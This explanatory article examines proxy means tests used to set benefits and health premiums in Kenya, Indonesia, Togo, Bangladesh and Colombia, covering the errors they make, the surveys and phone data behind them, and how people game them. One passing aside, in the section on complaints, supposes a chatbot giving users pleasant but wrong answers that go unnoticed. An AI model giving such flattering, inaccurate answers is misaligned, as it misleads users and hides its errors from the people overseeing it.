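A formula with an R-squared of zero would make the same prediction for everybody and so charge a flat fee, while one with an R-squared of 1 would charge everybody exactly 2.75%. Kenya's rural formula is about halfway between a flat fee and a true percentage charge, and the urban one is about two-thirds of the way.

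A household can be charged much more than the average for its level. In the survey data, the reporters found an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County who sometimes skipped meals. Because they had a covered toilet and a radio, and he had completed a year of vocational school, the formula would have set their premium at more than 2.5 times the right amount.

The reporters also counted exclusion errors. Of the poorest 40% of households, the formula placed 39% above that group, and of the poorest 25%, it placed more than half too high. These families would get nothing from an aid programme, while in Kenya they are charged a higher premium. They are excluded later, when a hospital turns them away because they haven't paid it.

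*Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025) described a PMT for the same purpose that looked far more accurate. David Khaoya was an early developer of the government's tool. The paper used lasso, a form of regression that drops variables which add little. It reported an exclusion error of 25.9% for the poorest 40% and only 2.7% for the poorest 25%. The second figure is hard to believe, since exclusion errors normally rise as the target group gets smaller and poorer. The authors withdrew the paper in May 2026, the month the investigation appeared, and the withdrawal notice gives no reason.

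### Errors by group

Studies of PMTs usually report one error rate for the whole population. Following research on fairness in machine learning, Lighthouse Reports compared groups to find which poor households the formula was most likely to classify as not poor.

The means test was more likely to misclassify poor households that had electricity, lived in richer counties, were made up mostly of women, or had a head who had finished secondary school. Each of these groups is better off than average, so the test scores its poor members as better off than they are.

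To see why, suppose that 20 of 100 households with electricity are poor, compared with 60 of 100 households without it. A formula that used only this variable would classify every household with electricity as not poor and every household without it as poor. It would miss all 20 poor households in the first group and none of the 60 in the second. Adding variables reduces this difference in miss rates, but does not remove it unless they identify the poor households within each group.

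Poor households with electricity might be missed more often simply because they are closer to the poverty line, where mistakes are easy to make. To test this, the reporters ran another regression, with misclassification as the outcome, that accounted for consumption and all the formula's variables together. Several traits were still associated with a higher chance of being missed.

Schooling, for example, may be a good guide to what someone could earn, but the premiums were meant to reflect what people earned at the time. In Meru County the reporters found a young woman who worked as a farmhand, usually walked four kilometres to work and ate less than she wanted to. The formula put her income at nearly double what she actually earned, partly because she had finished high school.

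### The consultants' warning

The authority had hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to evaluate the formula before launch. In a report finished at the end of September 2024, IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey contained too many middle-income households and too few from very poor areas, and several economic shocks had hit Kenyans since surveyors collected the data. IDinsight wrote that without new data, the authority was "highly likely to miscalculate" contributions.

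One of the reporters' sources said the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had also warned that the formula would handle Kenyans' irregular earnings poorly.

No newer national survey was available, so IDinsight proposed changes to the method. One model would sort households into low, middle and high incomes, and further models would then place each household in a narrower band. The first model would leave out some of the assets and personal traits. Fixed rules would override the result in certain cases. For example, any household whose head was retired, a housewife or out of work would go into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings a month. At 2.75% of income, even a household at the top of that band would owe only 275 shillings, so all of them would pay the 300-shilling minimum. This rule would protect a destitute widow, but it would also give the minimum premium to a retired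 manager who lives on rents.

IDinsight reported a slight overall gain and "a 7% improvement in predictions for low-income households". But when the reporters rebuilt the revised method, they found that it put only 47% of households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the original regression, and overcharged a larger share of low-income households.

Both results could be true. IDinsight ran its own survey in 2024, while the reporters tested the changes on households from the 2021 survey. A method adjusted to recent conditions might do better on the new households and worse on the old ones. The reporters' reconstruction of the method may also have differed in some details. Finally, a household placed one band too high counts the same as one placed four bands too high, so the number of households in the correct band could fall even as the worst overcharges became rarer.

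IDinsight's claim is still the weaker of the two. The consultants said they could not guarantee an overall improvement or give accuracy figures, because they had no current nationally representative data. The reporters at least had a national sample and published their code. To settle the question, someone would need to measure consumption in a new national sample and run both versions on it.

It is unclear which version of the model is used to set premiums. IDinsight delivered its code before the launch, but the authority described the original regression in its November 2025 reply.

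### Relying on the poor to complain

Khaoya worked on the early design as a health economist at Palladium, a consultancy funded by the US aid agency. He told the reporters that the designers could try to classify poor households correctly and undercharge some rich ones, or protect the revenue from the rich and overcharge some of the poor. The government chose to protect the revenue, he said, because a rich person who gets a low bill "will never own up". A poor person who gets a high bill has every reason to appeal, and the authority can then correct the mistake.

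The point about the rich is sound, but acting on it would mean choosing a loss function that penalised understating a household's means more than overstating them, the reverse of the quantile regression Brown and colleagues tried. The regression the authority disclosed penalises both equally, so if the government's preference affected the bills, it did so at some other stage. The rebuilt formula still undercharges most of the wealthiest households, so the policy seems to have burdened the poor without raising the revenue that was supposed to justify it.

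Relying on appeals puts a heavy burden on the person who is overcharged. She has to know that she can object, do so before she needs treatment, and persuade a reviewer that she is poorer than the formula predicts. As Kidd and colleagues warned, she can correct a mistake on the form, such as a radio she does not own, but she cannot correct the formula. The government uses a formula because income records are lacking, so it is much harder for her to prove that she earns 11,000 shillings a month.

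The investigation documents one appeal. Florence Atieno, from a poor neighbourhood of Nairobi, struggled to pay her premium while she was pregnant and used the automated appeal line. It rejected her appeal without giving a reason.

Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living, put off joining until she broke her leg. The Elephant reports that the hospital told her to pay 7,800 shillings, a year's premium at 650 a month. Her friends raised less than half of it. The hospital sent her home and brought her back a week later for the operation. She has not been able to afford further payments. A review that took weeks would have come too late for someone in her position.

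Two women's experiences cannot show how often appeals work. The authority would have to publish how many people appeal, what they were charged and what happened to their cases. Research on an earlier Kenyan programme suggests that poor people often lack the information they need to appeal. For *Poverty Is a Social Issue, Not a Mathematical Problem*, Maritim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 people involved in a scheme that gave free health insurance to poor households in 2020–2022. One obstacle they found was that some beneficiaries did not know they had cover.

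People who think their premium is too high can also choose not to pay it. *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (allAfrica, 2026), a guide by the fact-checkers Africa Check, reports that the authority had 12.6 million principal members from the informal sector and 4.2 million from the formal sector at the end of March 2026. Only 4.78 million of them were active contributors. Even if all of these contributors came from the informal sector, about 62% of informal-sector members would not be contributing. If every formal-sector member were contributing, the figure would be about 95%.

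Overcharging cannot explain all of this. Few informal workers paid under the old flat fee either, and hospitals complain that the authority owes them money, which gives people another reason to stay away. But the figures undermine the idea that overcharged households will appeal, so the authority cannot assume a bill is right just because nobody has contested it.

Complaints also give a distorted picture of a formula's errors, because undercharged households have no reason to complain. The authority would learn more by visiting a random sample of members and measuring what they consume. A chatbot developer who relied on complaints would probably face a similar problem, because a user who receives a pleasant but wrong answer may never find out. This comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect because an overcharged family at least sees its bill.

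### The authority's reply

The authority answered the investigation in May 2026, and Bosire reports its case in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. Under the old system, it said, some informal workers paid 5% of their income while high earners paid as little as 0.17%. The new rate is the same for everyone, the government pays for households its social protection records identify as destitute, and anyone who disagrees with an assessment can ask for a review. The authority also said that 92% of informal households are assessed at 850 shillings a month or less.

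The comparison with the old system is somewhat persuasive. A formula that explains half of the variation in consumption is less regressive than a flat fee, and Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that it did not compare the PMT with any alternative. Other ways of finding poor people have failed in Kenya too. A ministry chose the beneficiaries of an insurance subsidy programme that began in 2014, and about 65% of them came from the wealthiest groups, according to Maritim and colleagues. But the new system charges everyone the same share of their predicted means, so the share of their actual means varies. The hypothetical couple with 11,000 shillings would pay about 509 a month, slightly more than the old flat fee. According to the authority's own figures, more than half of informal households now face a bill above 500 shillings.

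The 92% figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a regression that pulls its predictions towards the average will produce many moderate bills whether or not they go to the right people. One of the critics' figures is also weak evidence. The Elephant says that 650 shillings a month can be 10% or more of the income of someone below the poverty line, which seems to treat the urban line of 7,193 shillings a month as the income of a whole household. If the line is per person, like the consumption figures in the audit, a family of four living on it has about 28,800 shillings a month, and 650 is just over 2% of that. The rebuilt formula is better evidence than either figure, because only comparing each household's bill with its actual means can show who is overcharged.

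The authority also pointed to a plan that lets people pay in instalments. Members pay four months' premiums up front and spread the rest over 20 months without interest, according to The Star's *All you need to know about Lipa SHA Pole Pole* (2025). At Nduta's rate the first payment would be 2,600 shillings instead of 7,800, but the plan does not correct a premium that was set wrongly.

In July 2026 President William Ruto announced that the government would abandon means testing for university funding, and Senator Boni Khalwale urged him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance (allAfrica, *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn*, 2026). In late November the means test and the 2.75% rate were still in use, and Ruto was citing 33.7 million registrations as a success. On 30 November the health ministry defended the scheme again and named cross-subsidy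 among its principles (allAfrica, *How SHA Works*, 2026). Cross-subsidy depends on charging richer households in full, which the rebuilt formula mostly fails to do.

Nyambura (2026) reports in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* that the authority has promised to refine the formula as registration brings in more household data. Registration forms record roofs, radios and schooling, but not what a family consumes. With millions more forms, the authority could learn how common each trait is, but not how well it predicts a household's means. To refit the formula, the authority needs a new survey of consumption, which is what IDinsight said was missing before the launch.

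## Indonesia, Togo and Bangladesh: what better information changed

A new survey should narrow the prediction gap in Kenya, but it would not help families who never registered, or families the whole village considers poor even though their recorded consumption is above the line. Reforms in Indonesia, Togo and Bangladesh help show how much each problem matters, because each reform changed a different kind of information and researchers measured the errors that remained.

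### Asking the neighbours

Indonesia had good reason to look for other ways to identify poor households. The World Bank estimated that the national cash transfer programme missed 47% of the intended households in 2005–2006. When the programme returned in 2008, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because people were so unhappy with the lists of recipients. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues then ran an experiment with the national statistics bureau in 640 neighbourhoods across three provinces, described in *Targeting the Poor* (2012).

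Each neighbourhood had about 54 households and received a fixed number of one-off payments of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), slightly more than a labourer's daily wage. Because the number of payments was fixed, differences in error could not come from differences in coverage. Before anyone mentioned the programme, surveyors recorded the consumption of a sample of households so that the researchers could check the lists against it.

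A lottery assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods. In 209 of them, enumerators visited every household, recorded 49 traits and calculated a proxy means test (PMT) score. In 214, residents held a meeting to rank households along a string that ran from poorest to best-off. A facilitator drew cards with the households' names in random order and asked whether each household was better or worse off than those already on the string. In the remaining 217, residents held the same meeting, but enumerators then visited the lowest-ranked households, one and a half times as many as there were places, and PMT scores determined the final selection.

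The table adds the estimated difference for each method to the PMT average. Inclusion error here is the share of *non-poor* households accepted.

| | PMT | Meeting | Meeting, then PMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households misclassified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Exclusion error | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Inclusion error | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Complaints in the comment box | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who found the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
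| Administrative cost per neighbourhood | $146 | $65 | $166 |

As a share of the households selected, inclusion error was roughly 41% for the PMT and 48% for the meetings.

The PMT was slightly more accurate than the meetings. The difference in exclusion error could easily be chance, and most of the meetings' extra mistakes involved households close to the cutoff. Among the very poorest, the meetings did at least as well. Alatas and colleagues simulated a regular payment of 100,000 rupiah a month and found that the poverty rate would fall from 33.9% to 31.5% with the PMT and to 32.0% with the meetings, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

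The researchers tested a common worry about such meetings, that local leaders will steer money to their relatives, by restricting half of the meetings to a few people whom the neighbourhood head had invited. The error rate was the same as in the open meetings, and leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive money under community ranking than under the PMT. Tiredness may have mattered more than favouritism. Meetings took an hour and forty minutes on average, and the last household ranked was 5.6 percentage points more likely to be misclassified than the first, although the evidence for this is weak.

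The combined method has little to recommend it. It cost the most, was no more accurate than a meeting alone, and drew more complaints. Its main purpose was to stop leaders from capturing the money, but they were not doing so.

### What the villagers meant by "poor"

Before the experiment, surveyors asked people to rank some of their neighbours in private and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The researchers compared these answers with the final lists using correlations, where 1 would mean that two rankings were identical.

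| Correlation of the final ranking with | PMT | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption recorded in the survey | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Households' assessments of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The middle row is weak evidence because people from the same neighbourhood produced both rankings. The last row is better evidence. Families' own views of how poor they were matched the meetings' rankings more closely than the formula's.

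Alatas and colleagues think it unlikely that the villagers' rankings differed from consumption mainly because villagers were trying to rank consumption but lacked the information. Neighbours' rankings helped to predict a household's consumption even after the researchers accounted for its PMT score, so the neighbours knew things that the formula left out.

The villagers' rankings also differed from consumption in consistent ways. Among households with the same consumption per person, villagers ranked those headed by a widow about 10 places lower on a scale of 100. They also ranked households as poorer if the head had little schooling or a member was disabled or seriously ill. They ranked large households as better off, presumably because people who live together share costs. They did the same for households with bank savings or a relative among the local leaders, perhaps because such families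 can get through a bad month. This suggests that villagers were judging how well a household could earn and cope, as well as what it had recently consumed.

Another possible explanation for the schooling result is that villagers could see education more easily than consumption and gave it too much weight. They might then have ranked someone like the Kenyan farmhand with a high-school education too high, as the formula did. Giving education this much weight is easier to defend when the aim is to help people with poor long-term prospects than when a bill depends on current income.

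The PMT was slightly better if consumption is the right measure of welfare. But if welfare includes the ability to cope, some of the meetings' "errors" were faults in the reference measure, and predicting consumption more accurately would not correct them. The same presumably holds for a chatbot whose reviewers and users value different things, although the villagers knew the people concerned and reviewers usually do not.

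The higher satisfaction deserves some caution. The payment was a one-time $3, and people would have more reason to manipulate a meeting that decided a large, regular benefit. The experiment also ended before anyone could learn how to manipulate the meetings.

### Families missing from the registry

In the Indonesian experiment, enumerators visited every household in the PMT neighbourhoods, which national programmes seldom do. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* cites a median coverage of 21% of households for registries that use PMTs, with a range from under 1% in Belize to over 99% in Argentina.

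In 2012 Indonesia set up a much larger registry, the Unified Database, meant to contain the poorest 40% of the population. Planners used the 2010 census to predict every household's consumption and listed 27 million households for a visit. Communities then removed 7.7 million as not poor and added 8.4 million others, and enumerators could not find a further 2.6 million. About 25 million households ended up in the registry, where a separate PMT for each district ranked them.

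In *Finding the Poor vs. Measuring their Poverty*, Bah, Bazzi and colleagues (2017) matched the registry to an independent survey of 5,682 families in six districts. The poorest families had a little over a 60% chance of being in the registry. The survey had recorded all the traits in the formula, so the researchers could also score the missing families and see who would have qualified for the same number of places if enumerators had visited everyone.

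| Exclusion error | Only registered families scored | Every family scored |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance, poorest 10% | 48.4% | 33.5% |
| Health insurance, poorest 30% | 52.6% | 45.2% |
| Cash transfer, poorest 10% | 53.7% | 40.5% |
| Cash transfer, poorest 30% | 57.6% | 51.1% |

Bah and colleagues summarise this as a one-third reduction in exclusion among the poorest 10%. The calculated reductions for that group are 31% for the insurance programme and 25% for the cash transfer. For the poorest 30%, they are only 14% and 11%.

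The researchers then left the registry as it was and tried to improve the ranking by disqualifying families with more than about $40 in savings. This reduced exclusion error by only 2–5%. Similar rules based on gold, livestock or land had about the same effect.

Registration caused less than a third of the errors. The insurance programme had places for a third of the families in the survey, so a perfect ranking of everyone would have reached all of the poorest 10%. With every family scored, the programme still missed 33.5% of them. About 15 of the original 48.4 percentage points therefore came from registration, and about 33 from the scores (or from mistakes in the survey's own record of consumption). It still made more sense to spend money on registration, because home visits were known to fix that problem and nobody had an equally good fix for the scores.

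Visiting every household was also cheap. Bah and colleagues estimated that, at about $2 per household for data that would serve for three years, it would cost 11% of the extra benefits reaching the poorest 30% each year. The estimate covers only families with an expectant mother or a child under sixteen, because the survey included no others.

Visiting every household in only the poorer half of the districts is cheaper than a full survey, but it would leave the poorest families about 10 percentage points less likely to get insurance. Governments can also let families apply. In an Indonesian trial that Bah and colleagues describe, applications missed about as many poor people as a full survey did and cost less, although some of the poorest never applied. Families can also apply when their circumstances change, which helps because even a complete registry soon goes out of date. Around half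 of the Indonesians who were poor in 2009 were no longer poor in 2010.

Indonesia now has a national registry called DTSEN, and in 2026 households it had misclassified complained publicly. Maharda (2026), in *Getting social assistance targeting right*, argues that the government should refine the system rather than abandon it. To do that, officials would need to know why each complaint arose. A family may be missing from the registry, its entry may be wrong, or the formula may give it the wrong score from correct data. A better model would help only in the last case.

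In *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025) fitted separate models to clusters of neighbouring Indonesian districts and report that exclusion error fell from 28% to 20%. These rates look low partly because the target was the poorest 40%, who are much easier to identify than the poorest 10%. The test used only households that surveyors had already visited, so it cannot show what would happen to those outside a registry.

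### Phone records in Togo

Togo had no registry when it imposed lockdowns in April 2020, and its last census, from 2011, contained nothing about household wealth. The government started Novissi, an emergency programme that sent people about $10 every two weeks through their mobile phones. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes work on extending the programme to the countryside.

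The researchers first used wealth estimates derived from satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. There was enough money for 29% of the people in them. To choose among them, the researchers surveyed a sample of phone subscribers, matched their answers to records of how they used their phones, and trained a model to predict poverty from those records. The procedure resembles a PMT, but it uses records of calls and texts instead of household characteristics such as roofing material and radio ownership.

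The table shows what share of the poorest 29% each method would reach.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |
| Poorest cantons first | 33% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 39% | 45% |
| Poorest occupations first | 41% | 52% |
| Phone records | 47% | 50% |
| Newly fitted PMT | Not tested | 63% |

Phone records clearly beat the maps in the rural programme, but "poor" in that column means ranked as poor by a PMT. The researchers could not measure consumption over the phone, so they both trained and tested the phone model against the PMT, which explained about 48% of the variation in consumption. The 47% is therefore the share of people ranked as poor by the PMT whom the phone model, another proxy, also ranked as poor.

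The phone model's advantage almost disappeared in the national simulation, which used recorded consumption. Paying farm workers first, a rule that needs no phone data or machine learning, did slightly better. Maps work reasonably well when some regions are much richer than others, but phone records are needed to distinguish between families in cantons that are all poor. Consistent with this, the phone model's advantage grew when Aiken and colleagues limited the simulation to rural areas.

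Everyone in the rural test had a phone, but 15% of people lived in households without one, according to *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026). If these people were as likely to be poor as everyone else, the 47% would fall to about 40% of all poor people, and lower still if they were more likely to be poor. Neither a better model nor a map could have helped them, because Novissi paid people only by phone.

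The model's precision (the share of the people selected who were really poor) also fell by 10–14% when either the model or the phone data were about 18 months old. Aiken and colleagues note that this loss is nearly as large as the gain over geographic targeting. Precision fell partly because different people had become poor. The signs of poverty in the phone data can change too. If an operator cut its prices, for example, poor subscribers might start to make as many calls as richer ones used to.

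New phone records arrive every day at little cost and can pick up changes in people's circumstances. But as with Kenya's registration forms, only another survey can show how the records now relate to poverty. PMTs also go out of date, as the lags in the African surveys showed, though roofs probably change more slowly than calling habits.

### Phone records against house visits in Bangladesh

Togo's government was choosing between phone records and maps. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared phone records with a proxy means test (PMT) and with community meetings, in a programme that paid about $300 to each of 22,000 households in southern Bangladesh. The researchers measured the consumption of 5,006 households, held ranking meetings in 180 neighbourhoods and, with people's consent, obtained records from all four phone operators. They used these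 records to calculate 1,578 statistics on each phone number's calls, texts, movements and data use.

The programme was meant for the poorest 21% of households. According to Pritadrajati, phone records identified 32% of these households and the PMT identified 52%. Choosing the same number of households at random would have found about 21% of them, so the phone model's improvement over chance was roughly a third of the PMT's. The meetings were less accurate than the phone records, again measured against consumption, and they selected more widows and widowers, much as the Indonesian villagers did.

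A lack of phones is probably not the main reason for the difference, because the researchers found phone records for 94% of the households they surveyed. Information about a family's home and members predicts consumption better than its phone records do. The comparison favours the PMT somewhat, because the researchers fitted it to new data, let it use traits that applicants could easily misreport, and did not test how either method's accuracy would change over time.

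The results from the two countries are more consistent than they look. In Togo's national simulation, the newly fitted PMT also beat the phone model, by 63% to 50%. Phone records are most useful where there is no time or money to visit people, and less useful where every household has recently been surveyed.

The phone model can still be the better choice because it costs less. Aiken and colleagues calculate that it would be the best option for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, because house visits use up too much of the budget when a programme has little to give and many households to check. Their calculation treats consumption as welfare. Seasonal farm workers and people who sell food from home may leave few digital records, and Pritadrajati warns that a model's average accuracy can rise while it keeps missing the same households.

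### Dividing a budget between surveys, places and payments

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* offers a way to weigh these options against each other. It treats the data, the number of places and the size of the payment as choices, whereas most studies of targeting take them as given and look for the best formula. For each combination, a planner calculates how much good the best available selection would do and what the combination costs. At the best affordable combination, an extra dollar does the same good wherever it is spent. If it would do more good in surveys than in payments, the planner should move money into surveys.

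Suppose a district has 1,000 households, 300 of them poor, and a budget of $10,000 for payments of $100. A survey costs $13 per household, the median in the literature. Officials pay the lowest-scoring fifth of the households they survey, and 60% of these are poor. A phone model costs $1 per household, and 45% of its lowest-scoring fifth are poor. Any money left over goes to households at random.

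| Screening | Households screened | Spent on screening | Payments | Poor households reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | 100 | 30 |
| Survey at $13 | 300 | $3,900 | 61 | 36 |
| Phone model at $1 | 475 | $475 | 95 | 43 |
| Survey at $2 | 450 | $900 | 91 | 54 |

Five surveys at $13 each cost $65 and let officials direct one payment to a low-scoring household instead of a random one. This raises the chance that the money reaches a poor household from 30% to 60%. An additional random payment would also reach 0.3 more poor households on average, but it would cost $100. Surveys are therefore worth buying in this district as long as they cost less than $20 each. Surveying more than 300 households would not help further, because officials would find more low-scoring households than they could afford to pay.

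The less accurate phone model reaches more poor households than the $13 survey because it leaves money for 34 more payments. If each payment were $1,000 and the budget $100,000, the survey would reach 56 poor households and the phone model 45, since the cost of screening would hardly matter. If the survey cost $2 per household, about what Indonesia paid, it would reach more poor households than the phone model even with small payments.

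The researchers applied the framework to a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households, about a third of them poor. They started from a programme that surveys 20% of households and pays 5% of them $100 each. That division of the budget was about right for maximising the number of poor households reached, and a larger budget should have gone towards both surveying and paying more households.

The answer changed when they used a measure that gives more weight to the poorest. For someone who lives on *c* dollars a year and receives *b* dollars, the gain is

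gain = ½ × (1/c² − 1/(c + b)²)

By this measure, $100 does seven times as much good for a person who lives on $500 a year as for one who lives on $1,000. Both are below the poverty line of $3 a day, so a count of poor people reached would treat them as equal. Because the benefit depends so much on who gets the money, the planner should move some money from payments to surveys, and a new programme should spend much of its initial budget on data.

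The same formula helps explain the choice between larger payments and more of them. A second $100 for the person on $500 does about 60% as much good as the first, but still four times as much as giving that $100 to the person on $1,000. With 20% of Ethiopian households surveyed, the researchers found that a planner with a small budget should make larger payments to fewer people, and above a certain budget should switch suddenly to smaller payments for many more. When they let the planner also vary the share surveyed, the sudden switch disappeared.

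These calculations count the full cost of a survey in a single year. If officials used the data for three years, as Indonesia planned to, the annual cost would fall from $13 to about $4 per household, but by the end they would be choosing families using three-year-old information.

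## When people learn the formula: Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from surveys where nobody's benefits depended on the answers. Once money depends on a trait, people have a reason to manipulate it, which they can do in three ways. A family can misreport the trait. Indonesians are said to hide televisions and motorcycles under a tarpaulin when surveyors approach, according to Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*. A family can also change the trait itself without becoming any richer or poorer, as householders in England and Scotland did when they boarded up windows to avoid a window tax. Or it can change a choice that affects its livelihood, for example by turning down a registered job. Misreporting mainly makes the ranking less accurate, but turning down a job may also leave the family poorer.

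### Colombia: scores just under the cutoff

From 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed people in poorer neighbourhoods and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, under a system called SISBEN. An urban family that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipal staff ran the interviews and entered the answers. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials received the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet.

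*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the records of about 18 million urban residents. From 1998 there were suddenly far more people scoring just below 47 than just above it, and the gap widened until 2003. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained from a low score, show no such gap.

The economists used the formula to recalculate each score from the recorded answers. Most scores matched, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than the score itself. They then looked for families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month, and found about 415,000 people with suspicious records. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them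 scored 31, and all their forms listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker.

Individual families could hardly have arranged this. Camacho and Conover think local politicians were trading eligibility for votes, and they found a larger jump at the cutoff where mayoral elections were closer. From 1994 to 1997, when many people believed an interview was enough to qualify, municipalities instead conducted unusually many interviews around elections, especially just before the 1997 election. Voters also gradually learned about the cutoff, so the release of the formula may not explain the whole change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an estimate that the manipulation cost the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

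Colombia is a clear example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, but the adversaries were mostly the people who ran the measurement. A better regression would not have stopped them, because they could have found another set of answers that gave a low score.

### Indonesia: a question about televisions

Governments usually keep the formula secret, although anyone who answers the questionnaire can see which traits it covers. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether seeing the questions is enough to change behaviour. In its 2015 targeting census of 25 million households, Indonesia's government asked households in some randomly chosen provinces about flat-screen televisions and those in the others about the number of rooms in their home. It also varied whether it asked households about mobile phone SIM cards or toilets.

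About six months later, a separate national survey asked all four questions everywhere. Households in provinces where the census had asked about televisions were 15% less likely to report owning one. A year later, the difference had disappeared. Retailers' figures showed no fall in television sales, and the researchers estimate that at least 96% of the drop came from changes in reporting rather than in ownership. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

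This is good evidence that one new question does not stop people from buying televisions, but weaker evidence about a whole formula. Banerjee and colleagues put the implied tax at about 15% of extra consumption if families fully understood the test and responded to it, but one question among dozens would account for only a small part of that. The randomisation also covered only 34 provinces, which makes small effects hard to detect.

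The false answers appeared in a survey that statisticians use to calculate poverty rates, but that the government does not use to select beneficiaries. Analysts fit proxy means tests (PMTs) to surveys of this kind. If television owners hide their sets, the regression will understate how strongly owning a television indicates higher consumption. Gaming can therefore distort the data used to fit the next formula, as well as the applications scored by the current one.

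But survey answers can be biased without any gaming. *Proxy Means Testing Vulnerability to Measurement Errors?* (Gazeaud, 2020) used an experiment in Tanzania that randomly assigned eight versions of a consumption questionnaire to more than 4,000 households. Formulas fitted to the less reliable versions predicted consumption 5–27% less well than one fitted to the best version, and they made 10–34% more targeting errors when the poverty line was a fixed sum of money. The families had no formula to respond to, and the errors came from how the surveyors asked about consumption. An auditor who finds biased answers therefore cannot assume that families are gaming the test. The Indonesian experiment can separate the two causes, because households in both groups of provinces answered the same later survey.

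### Turning down registered work

Job choices may respond more than television purchases do. Pritadrajati studied the temporary cash transfers that Indonesia paid after cutting fuel subsidies in 2005, 2008 and 2013. In the year after the later rounds, employment fell by about 2% and formal employment by about 8%. The fall in formal employment came from recipients who did not move into formal jobs, as few people left formal jobs they already had.

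The transfers did not shrink as earnings rose, so recipients had no immediate reason to avoid better work. But the later rounds ranked households partly by occupation and employment status, and Pritadrajati suggests that people near the cutoff feared a registered job would cost them future help. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because Pritadrajati infers people's fears from their job choices. The effects were short-lived. Pritadrajati reports a similar pattern in Uruguay, where eligibility explicitly depended on registered earnings and formal employment fell.

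A review of seven randomised trials in six countries found no systematic evidence that cash transfers discourage work. That is compatible with the Indonesian result, because total employment can stay nearly constant while people choose informal jobs over formal ones.

### Choosing weights that allow for gaming

A formula's designer can leave out traits that are easy to fake, but this also throws away useful information. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, keep such traits and adjust their weights. They first estimate how hard each trait is to manipulate, then choose the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them.

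Suppose a formula pays β for each unit of a trait, and changing the trait by d units costs a person ½cd². The person gains from further changes until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at d = β/c. If the trait would naturally be x, the office therefore observes x + β/c. Let y be the payment that the office would make if it knew the truth. An ordinary regression minimises the average of

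(y − α − βx)²

while the strategy-robust version minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

Here α is a constant added to every payment. With several traits, β becomes a list of weights and c a table of costs.

An invented example shows how the weights change. An office wants to pay families according to need, which has a standard deviation of $10 across families. It has two indicators of need, both expressed in dollars: how few animals a family keeps and how poor its walls are. Each indicator equals true need plus unrelated error. The error variance is 50 for animals and 100 for walls. Animals predict need better, so an ordinary regression gives them a weight of 0.50 and walls 0.25.

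Nobody can fake the walls. But half of the families, whatever their need, can send animals to a relative before the visit, and exaggerating their need by d dollars in this way costs them d²/80. At a weight of 0.50 they exaggerate by $20 and collect an extra $10. If the office lowers everyone's payment by the average gain from faking, the mean squared error is

100(1 − β₁ − β₂)² + 50β₁² + 100β₂² + 400β₁⁴

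where β₁ is the weight on animals and β₂ the weight on walls. The last term is the error that faking adds. The total is lowest when β₁ is about 0.29 and β₂ about 0.35.

| | Weight on animals | Weight on walls | Gain from faking | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights, nobody fakes | 0.50 | 0.25 | None | $5.00 |
| Ordinary weights, half of families fake | 0.50 | 0.25 | $10.00 | $8.66 |
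| The same, with every payment cut by $5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $10.00 | $7.07 |
| Strategy-robust weights, half of families fake | 0.29 | 0.35 | $3.48 | $5.68 |

Lowering the weight on animals reduces both how much families exaggerate and how much they gain from each dollar of exaggeration, so halving the weight cuts the total gain from faking to a quarter. The weight on walls rises because walls indicate the same need as animals and can replace some of the lost information.

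Faking makes the predictions in this example less accurate because some families can fake more easily than others. If all of them could fake equally easily, they would all gain the same amount, the office could deduct it, and the ordinary weights would still predict best, though families would waste effort moving animals. If the neediest families found it easiest to fake, faking would be a sign of need and could improve the predictions.

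Björkegren and colleagues assume that when people change a trait in response to the formula, their true situation stays the same. This is reasonable when a family hides a goat, but wrong when someone takes a registered job that raises the family's income, so the method does not cover that kind of response.

### Paying people in Nairobi to game a phone app

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method on 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. The participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 aspects of their phone use, much as some Kenyan lenders do to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

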